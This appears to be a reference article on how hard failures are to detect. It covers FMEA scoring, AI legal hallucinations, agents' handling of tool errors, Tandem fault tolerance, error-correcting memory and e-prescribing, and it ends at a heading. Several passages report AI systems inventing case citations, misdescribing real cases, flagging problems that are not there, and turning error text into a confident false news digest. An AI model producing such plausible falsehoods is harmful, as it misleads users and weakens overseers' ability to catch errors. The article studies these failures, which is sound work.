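# Ranking AI failure modes by how hard they are to detect

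## What it means for a failure to be hard to detect

A failure mode is a specific way a system can fail. Engineers list the failure modes of a car part, a hospital procedure or a computer program, ideally before anyone depends on it, and estimate how much harm each would do, how often it would happen and how likely someone is to catch it in time. The last of these is the failure's detectability. AI errors range from crashes and pages of gibberish, which are impossible to overlook, to errors that read exactly like correct work. Developers tend to fix the frequent, obvious errors first because users complain about them. The errors that remain may be fewer, harder to catch, or both, and it is easy to mistake one of these outcomes for another.

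Two American court cases show the difference. In March 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injured knee, filed a brief that one of them had researched with ChatGPT. Many of the cases it cited did not exist. Judge Castel (2023) recounts in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks later that they could not find most of the cases, and that the court's own search also failed to find them. Catching this error takes no legal skill, because anyone who looks up the volume and page given for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* will find a different case.

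The errors in a brief filed in *United States v. Farris* (2026), in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, were harder to detect. A defence lawyer had drafted the brief with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. The sources that troubled the judges were all real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources cited for them. The brief also stated that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. Checking that *Washington* exists does not expose this error. Someone has to read the decision and compare it with the brief. The judges did, though they also had a clue, because the lawyer had left the file name as "CoCounsel Skill Results".

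In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, the barrister Matthew Lee sorts hallucinations into eight types. He considers a wholly invented case often the easiest to spot. He places a real case with a distorted holding (a misgrounded citation) among the harder ones, and doubts that current technical tools alone will deal with it. Both types can appear in the same brief. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI errors, lists ten fabricated authorities and seven misrepresented ones in the Mata brief.

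If a vendor connects the chatbot to a case-law database so that it can cite only real cases, will a judge miss fewer false statements, the same number, or more?

### Failure mode and effects analysis

The standard engineering tool for such questions is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team records each failure mode of a design with its cause and effects. *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models* (Renu, 2025) illustrates these terms with the Takata airbag recall. The inflator, a metal device that produces the gas for the airbag, exploded in some crashes, so "explosion" is the failure mode. The cause was a chemical that could react explosively after long exposure to heat, and the effect was metal shards flying at the passenger. Nobody predicted this at the design stage, and the recall grew to 67 million airbags, with 26 reported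 deaths.

The team then scores every failure mode on severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10. In rating tables from the University of Idaho, a severity of 10 means a life-threatening injury. One of the occurrence scales runs from 1, for one failure in a million events, to 10, for one in two or worse.

A high detection score means that the failure is hard to catch, which confuses people. *FMECA*, by Chris Johnson, reproduces a version of the car industry's scale. A 1 means that the "design control", the engineers' test or check, will almost certainly detect the failure or its cause. A 5 means that it has a moderate chance of doing so. A 10, labelled "Absolute Uncertainty", means that the control does not detect the failure, or that there is no control.

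Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Multiplying ten-point ratings for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection gives a score from 1 to 1,000, which a team can use to decide what to fix first. A team scoring the legal chatbot before the database goes in might give an invented case 7 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 2 for detection, for a score of 98. A real case with a false description might get 7, 4 and 8, for a score of 224. The second error is rarer but ranks higher because people are more likely to miss it. The formula has known faults, such as ranking a deadly failure low if it is rare and easy to spot. AIAG (2019), the American car industry's standards group, has replaced the formula with a table of action priorities that still uses the three ratings.

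### Loud and quiet failures

*Risk Priority Number* (Hayes, Cohen and Ferguson, 2014) gives a five-point scale for how hard defects in military systems are to detect. It shows what makes one software error easier to catch than another, which a ten-point scale that refers to "the design control" does little to explain. A defect scores 1 if the system raises an explicit alert or crashes, 2 if all but novices notice a visible malfunction straight away, and 3 if they notice it only after other steps of the work have finished. It scores 4 if a user may notice subtle symptoms without recognising the cause, and 5 if nobody can detect it in normal operation.

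Engineers call the two ends of that scale loud and quiet failures. A loud failure produces a signal, such as an error message, a crash or a refusal to answer. A quiet failure produces output that looks normal, so someone must check the content to find it. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms "loud" and "silent", for software that passes requests between applications and language models. In one of its silent failures, two processes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the later write erased the earlier one. The model then answered from a conversation with missing turns, while every request returned the web's standard success code and response times stayed normal. Pandey and Singh found the fault only because the score on a separate benchmark of conversational consistency had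 dipped.

They argue that engineers fix loud failures because alarms alert them, and that silent failures persist because nothing does. If so, ordinary maintenance already removes loud failures and leaves silent ones, even before anyone deliberately adds a safety measure. The argument is plausible, but their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

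In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested how AI agents, meaning language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling outside tools, respond to faulty tool calls. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated settings such as a file system and a travel-booking service, with exactly one faulty call in each faulty trial. In some trials the call returned an explicit error (a timeout, a missing tool or a rejected parameter). In others it succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. Another model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked properly, so part of the 58.8% is probably a general tendency to report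 problems. Adding a line to the prompt that asked two models to check every result made no difference.

Newer and stronger models show the same gap. *BuggyMLE* (2026) has coding agents repair machine-learning programs that contain planted bugs. Some bugs are visible because they lower the validation score that the program prints as it runs, while silent bugs corrupt only the final predictions. In one case, a labelling error left the validation score at 0.953 but reduced the score on the real test to 0.017. Every model tested, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, fixed silent bugs at a lower rate than visible ones.

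The detection rating is about catching a failure before it does harm, which is different from how loud the failure is. An exploding airbag inflator is about as loud as a failure can be, but the explosion was useless as a warning because it came at the same moment as the injury. For much AI output, a loud failure is also caught in time, since a user can discard an error message with little loss. But when an agent deletes the wrong files and then crashes, the crash comes too late to prevent the harm. For the same reason, Pandey and Singh go too far when they leave severity out of their scheme on the ground that detectability almost entirely determines it.

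### Detectable by whom, at what cost and by when

Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria* defines a detection score of 1 as "Current control(s) almost certain to detect the failure mode", so the rating depends on both the failure and the controls. If the controls change, the same failure needs a new score. A hospital scale in *Failure mode effect and criticality analysis of ultrasound device by classification tracking* also specifies who or what is needed to detect a fault. Faults that show on visual inspection score 1 or 2, those the operator can judge unaided score 3 or 4, and those that call for an engineer with professional tools score 5 or 6. Faults score 9 or 10 when known methods are not enough to detect them.

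How hard it is to detect an error in a legal citation also depends on the check used. A database lookup catches practically every invented case but no real case that has been misdescribed. A lawyer who reads each decision in full catches both. Calling a misdescribed case "hard to detect" therefore assumes that people will look up the case without reading the full decision.

Results on AI agents depend just as much on the detector and the task. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 58% of explicit tool errors and 34% of silent ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 noticed 59% and 28%. Kraishan's agents, some of them much weaker models, noticed 91% of the explicit errors they met. The two studies used different tasks and different criteria for noticing, but explicit errors were no harder to read in one than in the other.

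How often people check for a failure matters as much as how skilled they are at finding it. *Is a weekly qualitative picket fence test sufficient?* analyses checks on the multileaf collimators, the sets of moving metal leaves that shape the beam, of 11 radiotherapy machines. Experts rated the detection of faults at 4 when staff ran the test monthly, and the score for the same faults improved by two points when staff ran it weekly. Accendo Reliability's *Example of In-service Detection Scale* (2018) includes frequency in its definitions. Continuous automatic monitoring gets the best scores, scheduled checks come in the middle, and a fault that would most likely surface only in an unplanned offline inspection gets an 8.

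Whether a failure counts as detected also depends on the deadline for detecting it. In *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a hospital team rated the handling of tissue samples that surgeons send to the pathology laboratory during an operation. The team defined detectability as the likelihood of identifying a failure before it reached the next step or caused harm, so a mislabelled sample that somebody notices the following day counts as missed. The invented cases in the Mata brief count as missed or caught depending on which deadline is used. The law firm had missed all of them when it filed the brief on 1 March, but everyone knew about them by the time the court ruled on Avianca's motion.

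A detection rate means little without knowing who is looking, how much time they have, and before what event they must find the failure. Even then, the rating is still a judgement. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* reports average detection scores of 2.8 from human experts and 5.4 from language models for the same 79 failure modes.

### What a safety measure does to the failures that remain

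Suppose a safety measure removes most of a system's loud failures, and the failures that remain are mostly quiet. At least three processes could have produced this result.

The most innocent explanation is composition shift. The number of quiet failures has not risen, but they make up a larger share of the total because the loud ones are gone. *Software Testing Techniques* (Beizer, 1990) describes a version of this as the pesticide paradox, in which every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method cannot touch. Those bugs were in the program all along. Someone who examines the remaining failures will find each harder to spot than the old average, but if composition shift is the whole explanation, they would be wrong to conclude that the system has become more prone to quiet failures.

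Conversion, where the measure turns what would have been a loud failure into a quiet one, is worse. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) recorded in detail 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system built on language models, and one is a simple case of conversion. A component could not find a configuration file it needed. A fallback meant to keep the system running switched the component to an unfiltered mode instead of letting it stop with an error. It ran that way for five days, and nobody read the one log message about the change.

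Language models add their own variant, which Wu calls "fail-plausible", by turning errors into plausible falsehoods. In another of his incidents, a logging bug saved the text of a web error page in place of the day's news items. The model that wrote the daily digest used the error text as its source and produced a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The user received it as a routine digest, and no alarm went off. The trigger was a bug, not a safety measure, but the step that matters for conversion is where the model turned an error message into a fluent falsehood. Wu's records don't show how often this happens relative to ordinary crashes, because he wrote up only incidents that had a silent phase.

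In the third process, weakened checking, the people or systems looking for failures catch a smaller share of them because failures have become rarer or because trust has grown. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes how this could happen with AI when a system is right often enough to earn trust, its failures are plausible and intermittent, and users often do not check its output independently. The same thing happens between people. The lawyer who signed the Mata brief looked up none of its cases and read it only for style and grammar, because a colleague of more than twenty-five years had written it. The judges in *Farris* evidently saw a similar danger in trusted brands, since they warned lawyers that the duty to check remains even when a reputable legal publisher supplies the tool.

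A large volume of work can make failures harder to detect even when reviewers don't trust the system that produced it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns AI systems that do safety research, predicts that reviewers will be under pressure to get through large amounts of AI-written work quickly and will therefore catch fewer mistakes. Obvious failures may also be useful as warnings. A lawyer who finds one invented case in a brief will go through all the other citations with suspicion, but will get no such warning from a tool that never invents cases.

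Reviewers who no longer spend time on obvious errors have more time for subtle ones and might catch a larger share of them. Whether checking improves or weakens depends on whether they use the time that way.

These three processes change different scores in an FMEA table. Composition shift only lowers the occurrence score on the loud failure's row. Conversion raises the occurrence score on the quiet failure's row. Weakened checking raises the detection score, possibly on every row. If a team re-scores only the row it set out to fix, that row's risk priority number will normally drop in all three cases.

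### Counting missed failures

A little arithmetic separates the cases. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers, and no study measured them.

For each type of failure, let λ (lambda) be its rate, meaning the number of such failures expected in a given amount of use. Let d be the probability that some check catches a failure of that type before it does harm. The expected number of missed failures of that type is λ(1 − d), and the total is the sum over all types:

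missed failures = Σ λ(1 − d)

Suppose a system produces 100 loud failures and 10 quiet ones a month. Its users catch 95% of the loud failures and 20% of the quiet ones, so they miss 100 × 0.05 = 5 loud failures and 10 × 0.80 = 8 quiet ones, or 13 out of 110. A safety measure then removes 90 of the loud failures. The table shows the result, and how it changes if 20 of those 90 come back as quiet failures or if users' checking weakens instead.

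| Situation | Loud | Quiet | Missed | Missed as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the measure | 100 | 10 | 13 of 110 | 12% |
| 90 loud failures removed | 10 | 10 | 8.5 of 20 | 42.5% |
| 90 removed, 20 return as quiet | 10 | 30 | 24.5 of 40 | 61% |
| 90 removed, catch rates fall to 80% and 10% | 10 | 10 | 11 of 20 | 55% |

With composition shift alone, the missed share more than triples, from 12% to 42.5%, while the number of missed failures falls by about a third. The share describes how hard a typical remaining failure is to catch, but someone deciding whether to rely on the system should care mostly about the number, because it measures how many failures do harm. If the system produces 1,000 outputs a month and users discard every failure they catch, about 1.4% of the outputs they keep are wrong before the measure and about 0.9% after it, or 2.5% after it with 20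 conversions.

Weakened checking does limited damage in this example because so few failures remain to be missed. Even if users stopped catching quiet failures altogether, they would miss 10.5 a month, still fewer than the original 13. The measure would do net harm only if their catch rate for loud failures also fell below 70%. Conversion isn't limited in this way, because it draws on the large number of failures that the measure removed.

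How much conversion is too much? Suppose the measure removes R loud failures and a share c of them return as quiet ones. Removing the loud failures saves R(1 − d loud) misses. The returning ones add cR(1 − d quiet). The number of missed failures rises when the addition is larger than the saving, and R cancels from both sides, which leaves the break-even conversion share:

c = (1 − d loud) / (1 − d quiet)

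In the example, the break-even conversion rate is 0.05 / 0.80, or 6.25%. Users miss 12.5 failures a month if five of the 90 are converted, slightly fewer than before, and 13.3 if six are, slightly more. If checking also weakens and the catch rate for quiet failures drops from 20% to 10%, the break-even rate falls to about 4.3%.

By the formula, the better people already are at catching loud failures, the less they gain by removing them, and the smaller the share that has to turn silent to cancel the gain. With Kraishan's noticing rates in place of the invented ones, that share is 0.087 / 0.412, or about 21%. His agents also often reported problems when nothing was wrong, but this doesn't change the result if they did so equally often in every kind of trial, because the usual correction for guessing then shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The rates from *RITE* give 63%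 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 56% for GPT-5.5. Those agents overlooked so many explicit errors that a measure could turn more than half of them into silent ones and still leave fewer unnoticed. None of these figures is a safe margin for a real product, because noticing a problem is not enough to prevent the harm. In Kraishan's trials, agents that noticed the fault ended up in the right state about as often as agents that did not.

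The sum also treats every missed failure as equally bad, which is rarely true, so it should be weighted by severity. If s is the harm done by one missed failure of a given type, the quantity to compare before and after becomes Σ λ(1 − d)s, and the break-even share is multiplied by s_loud / s_quiet. If a missed quiet failure does three times the harm of a missed loud one, the break-even share falls from 6.25% to about 2%. Caught failures also do harm. Castel notes that an opposing party wastes time and money exposing fake cases, and a measure that removes 90 loud failures a month spares people that work even if all 90 would have been caught.

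## Fault-tolerant computers and error-correcting memory

In the 1980s the American manufacturer Tandem Computers sold machines for work that could not stop, such as running a bank's network of cash machines. Its engineers duplicated the hardware so that a broken part rarely brought a system down. Jim Gray, who worked there, counted the failures that still brought systems down, in 1985 and again in 1990. His counts show which failures remain in a large group of machines after a safety measure has removed most failures of one kind.

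*Fault Tolerance in Tandem Computer Systems* (Bartlett, Gray and Horst) calls Tandem's machines "single-fault-tolerant", meaning that any one part can fail without stopping the system. *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System* (Lee and Iyer, 1995) describes how this worked. A system had two to 16 processors, with two separate connections between them and two copies of the data on disk. Each important program ran as a pair. The primary did the work on one processor and regularly updated a backup on another. Every processor regularly sent the others an "I'm alive" message. When a processor halted, its messages stopped and the backups took over its work, usually in about ten seconds.

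Fault-tolerant computers that keep two copies of a part depend on the broken one stopping. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, calls a part "fail-fast" if it either does the right thing or stops. If one of two disks with the same data stops, the system can read the other. If the broken disk kept returning wrong data, the system would have two different answers and no way to tell which was right.

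*An Introduction to Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Nørvåg, 1999) explains how engineers make hardware fail-fast. They run two identical copies of a circuit, compare the outputs and stop at the first difference. This turns a quiet failure into a loud one, the reverse of conversion. The pair stops twice as often as a single circuit would, because a fault in either copy stops it, but it hardly ever passes on a wrong result. With three copies and a majority vote, the system can also keep running after one fault.

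Most of the gain comes from quick repair. If two disks each fail once a year and take a day to replace, one or the other fails twice a year, and the chance that its partner fails during the same day is about 1 in 365. Both are therefore out of action together about once in 180 years. In Gray's records, which covered more than 100 million hours of disk use, the average time between failures of a pair was over 5 million hours, or about 570 years.

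### The outages that remained

For the 1985 report, Gray examined seven months of failures from more than 2,000 systems. After he excluded early failures of new products and failures of disks that had no duplicate, 107 failures remained. Administration, meaning problems in operating, configuring and maintaining the machines, caused 42% of them. Software caused 25%, hardware 18%, and the environment, mainly power cuts and lost telephone lines, 14%. Gray estimated that about 50,000 hardware faults occurred in the same period and that fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service.

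Five years later the order had changed. Gray (1990), in *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990*, attributed 62% of reported outages to software and 15% to operations. He argued that software is bound to become the main cause of outages as the other parts of a system become more reliable, which is a composition shift, though he didn't use that term.

The rise in software's share doesn't prove this, since the software might also have been getting worse. Most of the evidence on rates supports Gray. *Fault tolerance (Transaction processing book)* (2024) quotes a textbook by Gray and Reuter, which reports that the amount of code tripled over the study period while the average time between software failures stayed almost constant. Huang's *Causes and impacts of failures and failure behaviors* summarises the census as showing a rise in software's share from 33% to 60%. If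 software kept failing at the same rate while its share rose that much, total outages must have fallen by about 45%.

Other figures fit less well. The average time between software failures was 30 years in 1990, according to Huang's notes, compared with 50 years in Gray's 1985 report. The earlier figure leaves out new products, so the two may not be comparable. But even if software did get that much worse, a system whose software fails once in 30 years and causes 62% of its outages would have an outage about every 19 years, compared with every 11 years in the 1985 report. Software's starting share of outages is also uncertain. It is 25% in Gray's report, 33% in Huang's notes and 43% in Nørvåg's account, though it rises over time in all three.

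Removing one kind of failure can also expose another. An MIT commentary on a paper by Gray and Siewiorek gives an invented example of a bug that always crashes a computer 420 hours (two and a half weeks) after startup. The old hardware fails so often that the computer rarely runs that long, so the bug causes a crash only about once every six weeks. With reliable new hardware, it causes one every two and a half weeks, so the unchanged software fails more than twice as often. Composition shift alone cannot produce extra failures like these, though people will notice each crash. If Tandem's software failures did stay at a steady rate, more reliable hardware probably exposed few extra failures there.

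### Bugs that disappear on a second try

Gray also theorized that most bugs left in mature software are Heisenbugs, which go away when someone looks for them. He named them after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and he called bugs that cause the same failure every time Bohrbugs, after the solid atom of Niels Bohr's model. Reviews, testing and months of use remove most Bohrbugs, because standard methods find them easily. The remaining bugs depend on rare circumstances, such as a counter overflowing, a brief device fault, or a race condition, in which two processes reach the same data in an unlucky order. If the program restarts and tries again, the circumstances have usually changed and the operation succeeds.

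Gray tested the theory on error logs from several dozen systems. The logs came from the spooler, a program that queues print jobs, which Tandem had built as a set of fail-fast processes. When one process detected a fault and stopped, its partner retried the operation. If the partner also failed, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. He found one Bohrbug among 132 software faults.

The ratio is striking, but the test covered only one program, and only the faults that the program's own checks had detected.

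By contrast, most of the serious bugs reported in three open-source programs of the late 1990s, the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database, were repeatable. Of 139 such bugs in released versions, 113 (81%) would occur every time a user repeated the same steps. One release of Apache, for example, crashed whenever someone submitted a very long web address. Another 14 bugs (10%) depended on a condition that a retry would probably not fix, such as a full disk. Only 12 (9%) were temporary faults that a retry would probably overcome.

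The counts disagree partly because Gray counted failures in a log, where one elusive bug can appear many times, while the open-source figures count each bug once, no matter how many failures it causes. Users may also be less likely to report a crash they cannot repeat, which would make Heisenbugs look rarer than they are. The open-source programs may never have reached the maturity that Gray's theory assumes, because developers were adding features so quickly.

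Lee and Iyer studied 200 reports of processor failures on Tandem machines in 1991, and their results help explain how both counts could be right. Analysts identified 100 distinct software faults, of which only 14 were race or timing problems. Yet the paired programs survived about 75% of the reported software faults that halted a processor. The backup ran the same code as the primary, but it started from a different state and received events in a different order, which often let it avoid the bug. So an ordinary programming mistake can behave like a Heisenbug if the second attempt differs enough from the first.

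In 72% of the reports with a confirmed software cause, someone had already reported the same fault. Lee and Iyer think the main reason is that customers who had not encountered a bug hesitated to install its fix because they feared it would cause new problems. Gray was probably right that careful testing leaves a larger share of elusive bugs, but the bugs that remain in practice also include many that engineers already understand.

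A bug that is hard to reproduce is hard to diagnose, but not necessarily hard to detect. In 26 of the 200 reports, analysts believed that software was to blame but had not yet found the fault. They knew that a failure had occurred because a processor had stopped, and an outage of the whole system is even more conspicuous. Tandem's records therefore show composition shift and some difficult diagnoses, but no sign that customers missed more failures than before.

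Gray estimated that Tandem heard about only half of its customers' outages, though the customers knew about the rest. He suspected that operators who had brought down a system were less likely to report it. He therefore gives two figures for the average time between failures, 7.8 years as reported and 3.8 years after allowing for the missing half. The missing reports mainly lead to an underestimate of the share of outages caused by operator errors and power cuts. Gray allowed for this in 1990 and still concluded that hardware was no longer a major source of outages.

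A count of outages also omits failures in which the machine kept running but produced wrong results. *Fault tolerance (Transaction processing book)* quotes Gray and Reuter on "system delusion", in which a computer runs normally but its records drift so far from the real world that people stop trusting them and then have no reason to correct them. Nobody could tell from Tandem's outage figures whether such failures became more or less common.

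### A code that corrects one error and hides two

Error correction can itself cause wrong results of this sort in computer memory. Memory stores bits, each a 0 or a 1, and radiation or a weak memory cell can flip one. An error-correcting code adds a few extra bits, which a circuit called the decoder can use to identify the flipped bit.

One of the simplest is the Hamming(7,4) code, named after the American mathematician Richard Hamming, which adds three check bits to every four data bits. The check bits occupy positions 1, 2 and 4 of a seven-bit word, and the data bits occupy positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each check covers a group of four positions:

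- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

When the memory stores a word, it sets the check bits so that every group contains an even number of 1s. When it reads the word back, the decoder tests each group and adds the numbers of the checks that fail. If one bit has flipped, the sum is its position. For example, an error at position 5 makes checks 1 and 4 fail. Their sum is 5, so the decoder flips bit 5 back.

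Now suppose the data are 0000, so the stored word is 0000000, and the bits at positions 1 and 2 flip. The word becomes 1100000. Checks 1 and 2 fail because each one's group contains a single 1, and check 4 passes. The sum of the failed checks is 1 + 2 = 3, so the decoder flips position 3 and produces 1110000. All three checks now pass, but the data bits are 1000 instead of 0000.

Both errors were in check bits, so the data were intact until the decoder changed them. All 21 possible pairs of errors produce wrong data. Every seven-bit pattern is either a valid word or one bit flip away from one, so the decoder can always turn what it receives into a valid word, even when that word is wrong.

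An engineer could use the same seven bits to detect errors without correcting them, by having the machine stop whenever a check fails. Every one-bit and two-bit error would then raise an alarm. Correction removes the alarms for one-bit errors, which are by far the most common, but it converts two-bit errors from alarms into wrong data that looks valid.

The usual remedy is to add an eighth bit that makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. A single error makes that number odd, while a double error leaves it even. In the example, the word becomes 11000000. The checks still point to position 3, but the number of 1s is even, so a single error cannot be the cause. The decoder leaves the word unchanged and reports an error.

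Three errors also defeat this code. If positions 1, 2 and 4 all flip, the number of 1s is odd, as it would be after a single error, and the failing checks add up to 7. The decoder flips position 7, again changing a data bit when all the data bits were correct, and delivers 0001 with no alarm.

The following figures are calculated, not measured. They show the results for a million reads if each bit has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, which is far higher than the chance in working memory.

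| Memory design | Reads that raise an alarm | Reads that return wrong data without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Four data bits, no check bits | 0 | 3,994 |
| Seven bits, stop at any failed check | 6,979 | 0.007 |
| Seven bits, correct every apparent single error | 0 | 21 |
| Eight bits, correct single errors and stop at double ones | 28 | 0.06 |

Whether correction makes silent errors rarer depends on what it replaces. Compared with memory that has no check bits, the seven-bit correcting code cuts silent errors by a factor of about 190. Compared with memory that stops at any failed check, it raises them about 3,000-fold, even though it turns only 0.3% of those alarms into wrong data. When the old alarm caught every error that triggered it, replacing it with correction prevents no silent errors, so the break-even share of alarms converted to wrong data is zero. The eight-bit code still stops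 on 28 reads in a million, but it makes silent errors several hundred times rarer than the seven-bit correcting code.

Multiple errors are more common in real memory than this calculation from the single-error rate suggests, because memory errors are not independent. A fault in a wire that several cells share can corrupt many bits at once.

### Correction that hides the warning

Correcting an error also removes the evidence that something was going wrong. Patterson (2002), in *An Introduction to Dependability*, illustrates this with disks. If a disk corrects a bad sector internally, the system that manages the group of disks receives correct data and doesn't detect the fault. If the disk can't correct it but the group can, the operating system receives correct data and doesn't detect the fault either.

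Memory chips can also hide faults by correcting them. In many servers the memory controller, the circuit between the processor and the memory, corrects errors and can record each correction. Newer chips, including DDR5 chips, also correct single errors internally before sending out any data. When one cell fails, the chip corrects its output at every read, so the controller receives error-free data. The controller may get no sign of the fault until a second cell in the same group fails.

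By then the sign may be misleading. As in the Hamming example, the decoder can respond to two errors by flipping a third, correct bit, so an engineer who looks at the chip's output may blame a working cell. The extra flip can also defeat the controller's own code. If all three bad bits fall within one word of a controller code that detects double errors, the controller may miscorrect that word into another valid one. Without the extra flip, it would have detected the two errors and raised an alarm.

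Minesh Patel and colleagues worked on both problems. Manufacturers keep the codes inside their chips secret, so in 2020 the researchers presented BEER, a method for working them out from the outside. Memory cells lose their charge unless the computer refreshes them regularly. The researchers wrote chosen patterns, held back the refresh until cells began to fail, and recorded where the decoder introduced errors. A program could then deduce the code from the positions of those errors. A year later they presented HARP, which looks for weak cells before they do harm. To find them efficiently, HARP bypasses the chip's correction and reads the raw data bits. It relies on a second code in the controller to catch errors that the first decoder introduces.

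### Processors that miscalculate without an alarm

An error-correcting code can protect a number while it is in memory, but it offers no protection if the processor calculates the wrong number. *Cores that don't count*, a 2021 paper by Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google, describes how a large data-processing system began to give wrong answers after a change to a software library. The change was correct, but it made the servers use certain instructions more often, and a few processor cores (the units that carry out a program's instructions) executed those instructions wrongly. One faulty core made consistent mistakes in encryption. It could decrypt its own output, so a test on that core alone revealed no error, but any other core that decrypted the same data produced gibberish.

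Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, traced a similar fault the same year in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*. Files were going missing from a system that stored them in compressed form. The software calculated each file's size before unpacking it, but one core sometimes returned zero, so the software treated the file as empty and skipped it. The engineers narrowed the fault down to one kind of calculation. When computing the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, the core returned 0 instead of 156, though it got 1.1 to the power of 52 right.

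Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines. Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors. Both rates are very roughly one in a thousand and include only detected faults. People at Google suspected particular machines after crashes or corrupted data, and deeper testing confirmed about half of their suspicions.

The check for these faults was missing from the start, so they are not a case of conversion. But they break the assumption behind Tandem's design, because a core that miscalculates does not stop. It would keep sending its "I'm alive" messages while its backup waited. Running every calculation twice on different cores and comparing the results would catch most of these errors, but would take about twice the computation.

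The problem is more pressing when training a large AI model, because thousands of processors work on one calculation and exchange results at every step. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta listed 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, and attributed six of them to silent data corruption. Those six do not include any corruption that did not interrupt training.

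Jeffrey Ma and colleagues examined what undetected errors might do in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). They ran the same training on healthy machines and on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service for silent errors. In most cases the errors changed individual calculations only slightly, but the models could still end up with different internal values, and on some machines the training error jumped suddenly. Engineers can investigate a jump, but a model that has drifted to different values without one looks like any other trained model, and nobody would normally have a healthy copy to compare it with.

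### Reporting corrected errors

For memory, the remedy is to report errors as well as correct them, which restores the warning to engineers without interrupting users. If a controller logs each corrected error with its address, operators can replace a memory module when its error count starts to rise. DDR5 chips have a similar function that periodically reads through the memory, corrects what it can and makes a count of the errors available to the rest of the system.

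Tandem's machines worked in much the same way. Gray could count 132 spooler faults because each one was logged, even when the partner process completed the job. Lee and Iyer analysed 174 software failures, of which 138 halted only one processor. The system could keep running after those 138, but each of these still led to a report that an analyst could study.

Reporting works best when cells wear out one at a time, because single errors then appear before double ones. It gives no warning when one event damages several bits at once. The log can also be wrong, as in the Hamming example, where it would record a successful correction at position 3 even though nothing had been wrong there. An engineer who saw repeated corrections in the same word would still have reason to test it. A processor core that miscalculates produces no correction to log, so Google and Meta have to search for such cores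 by running calculations whose answers they already know.

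## Hospital prescriptions moved from paper to computer

A handwritten prescription can fail the way Tandem's engineers wanted hardware to fail. If a pharmacist can't read the dose, or the doctor left it out, work on the order stops until somebody phones the doctor. Computerised prescribing removes most of these errors because the doctor picks the drug, dose and route (such as by mouth or into a vein) from menus, and the software can refuse an order with an empty field.

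The menus make a different error possible. Pharmacy staff interviewed for *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* described doctors ordering the next drug on the list, such as methotrexate, which treats cancer and arthritis, instead of methotrimeprazine, a sedating antipsychotic. The staff thought this mistake very unlikely in a handwritten order because the drugs are so different. The electronic order is complete and legible, so a pharmacist has to know something about the patient to catch the error. In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, 18 of 23 prescribers mentioned picking the wrong item from a list. Prescribers also described ordering the right drug for the wrong patient.

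### Before and after in two Sydney hospitals

In *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues (2012) counted both kinds of error at two teaching hospitals in Sydney. One hospital installed the Cerner Millennium system and the other installed MedChart. Three wards switched to computers, while three more at the Cerner hospital stayed on paper for comparison. Three pharmacists from outside the hospitals reviewed the patients' drug charts every day, for at least two months before the switch and two months after on most wards.

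The pharmacists called an error procedural if the order was unclear, incomplete or in breach of the formal rules for prescriptions. They called it clinical if the order itself was wrong, for example in its drug, dose or route. They also graded each error's actual or potential severity, and "serious" meant at least a longer hospital stay, surgery or a lasting loss of bodily function. These are the combined rates for the three wards that switched:

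| Errors per 100 admissions | On paper | On computer |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 303 | 25 |
| Clinical | 102 | 139 |
| All errors | 406 | 164 |
| Serious errors of either kind | 25 | 14 |

Clinical errors rose from a quarter of all errors to 85%, mostly because other errors fell. The rate of clinical errors also rose, but that rise was statistically significant on only one of the three wards.

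According to *Prescribing errors in children*, errors at a children's hospital fell from 78 to 25 per 100 prescriptions after it introduced computerised ordering. Wrong choices of drug rose only from 102 to 109, and wrong choices of dose stayed at 203, even though the later set of prescriptions was slightly larger. Together, these two types rose from 17% to 46% of all errors without becoming more common.

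In Sydney, serious errors fell by 44% on the computer wards and by 17% on the wards that kept paper. Nearly all of that difference came from serious procedural errors, which dropped on the computer wards from 81 in 1,053 admissions to 3 in 629. Serious clinical errors fell by similar amounts, 23% on the computer wards and 21% on the paper wards, which suggests that the computers did little to stop dangerous choices.

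### Errors that the software helped to cause

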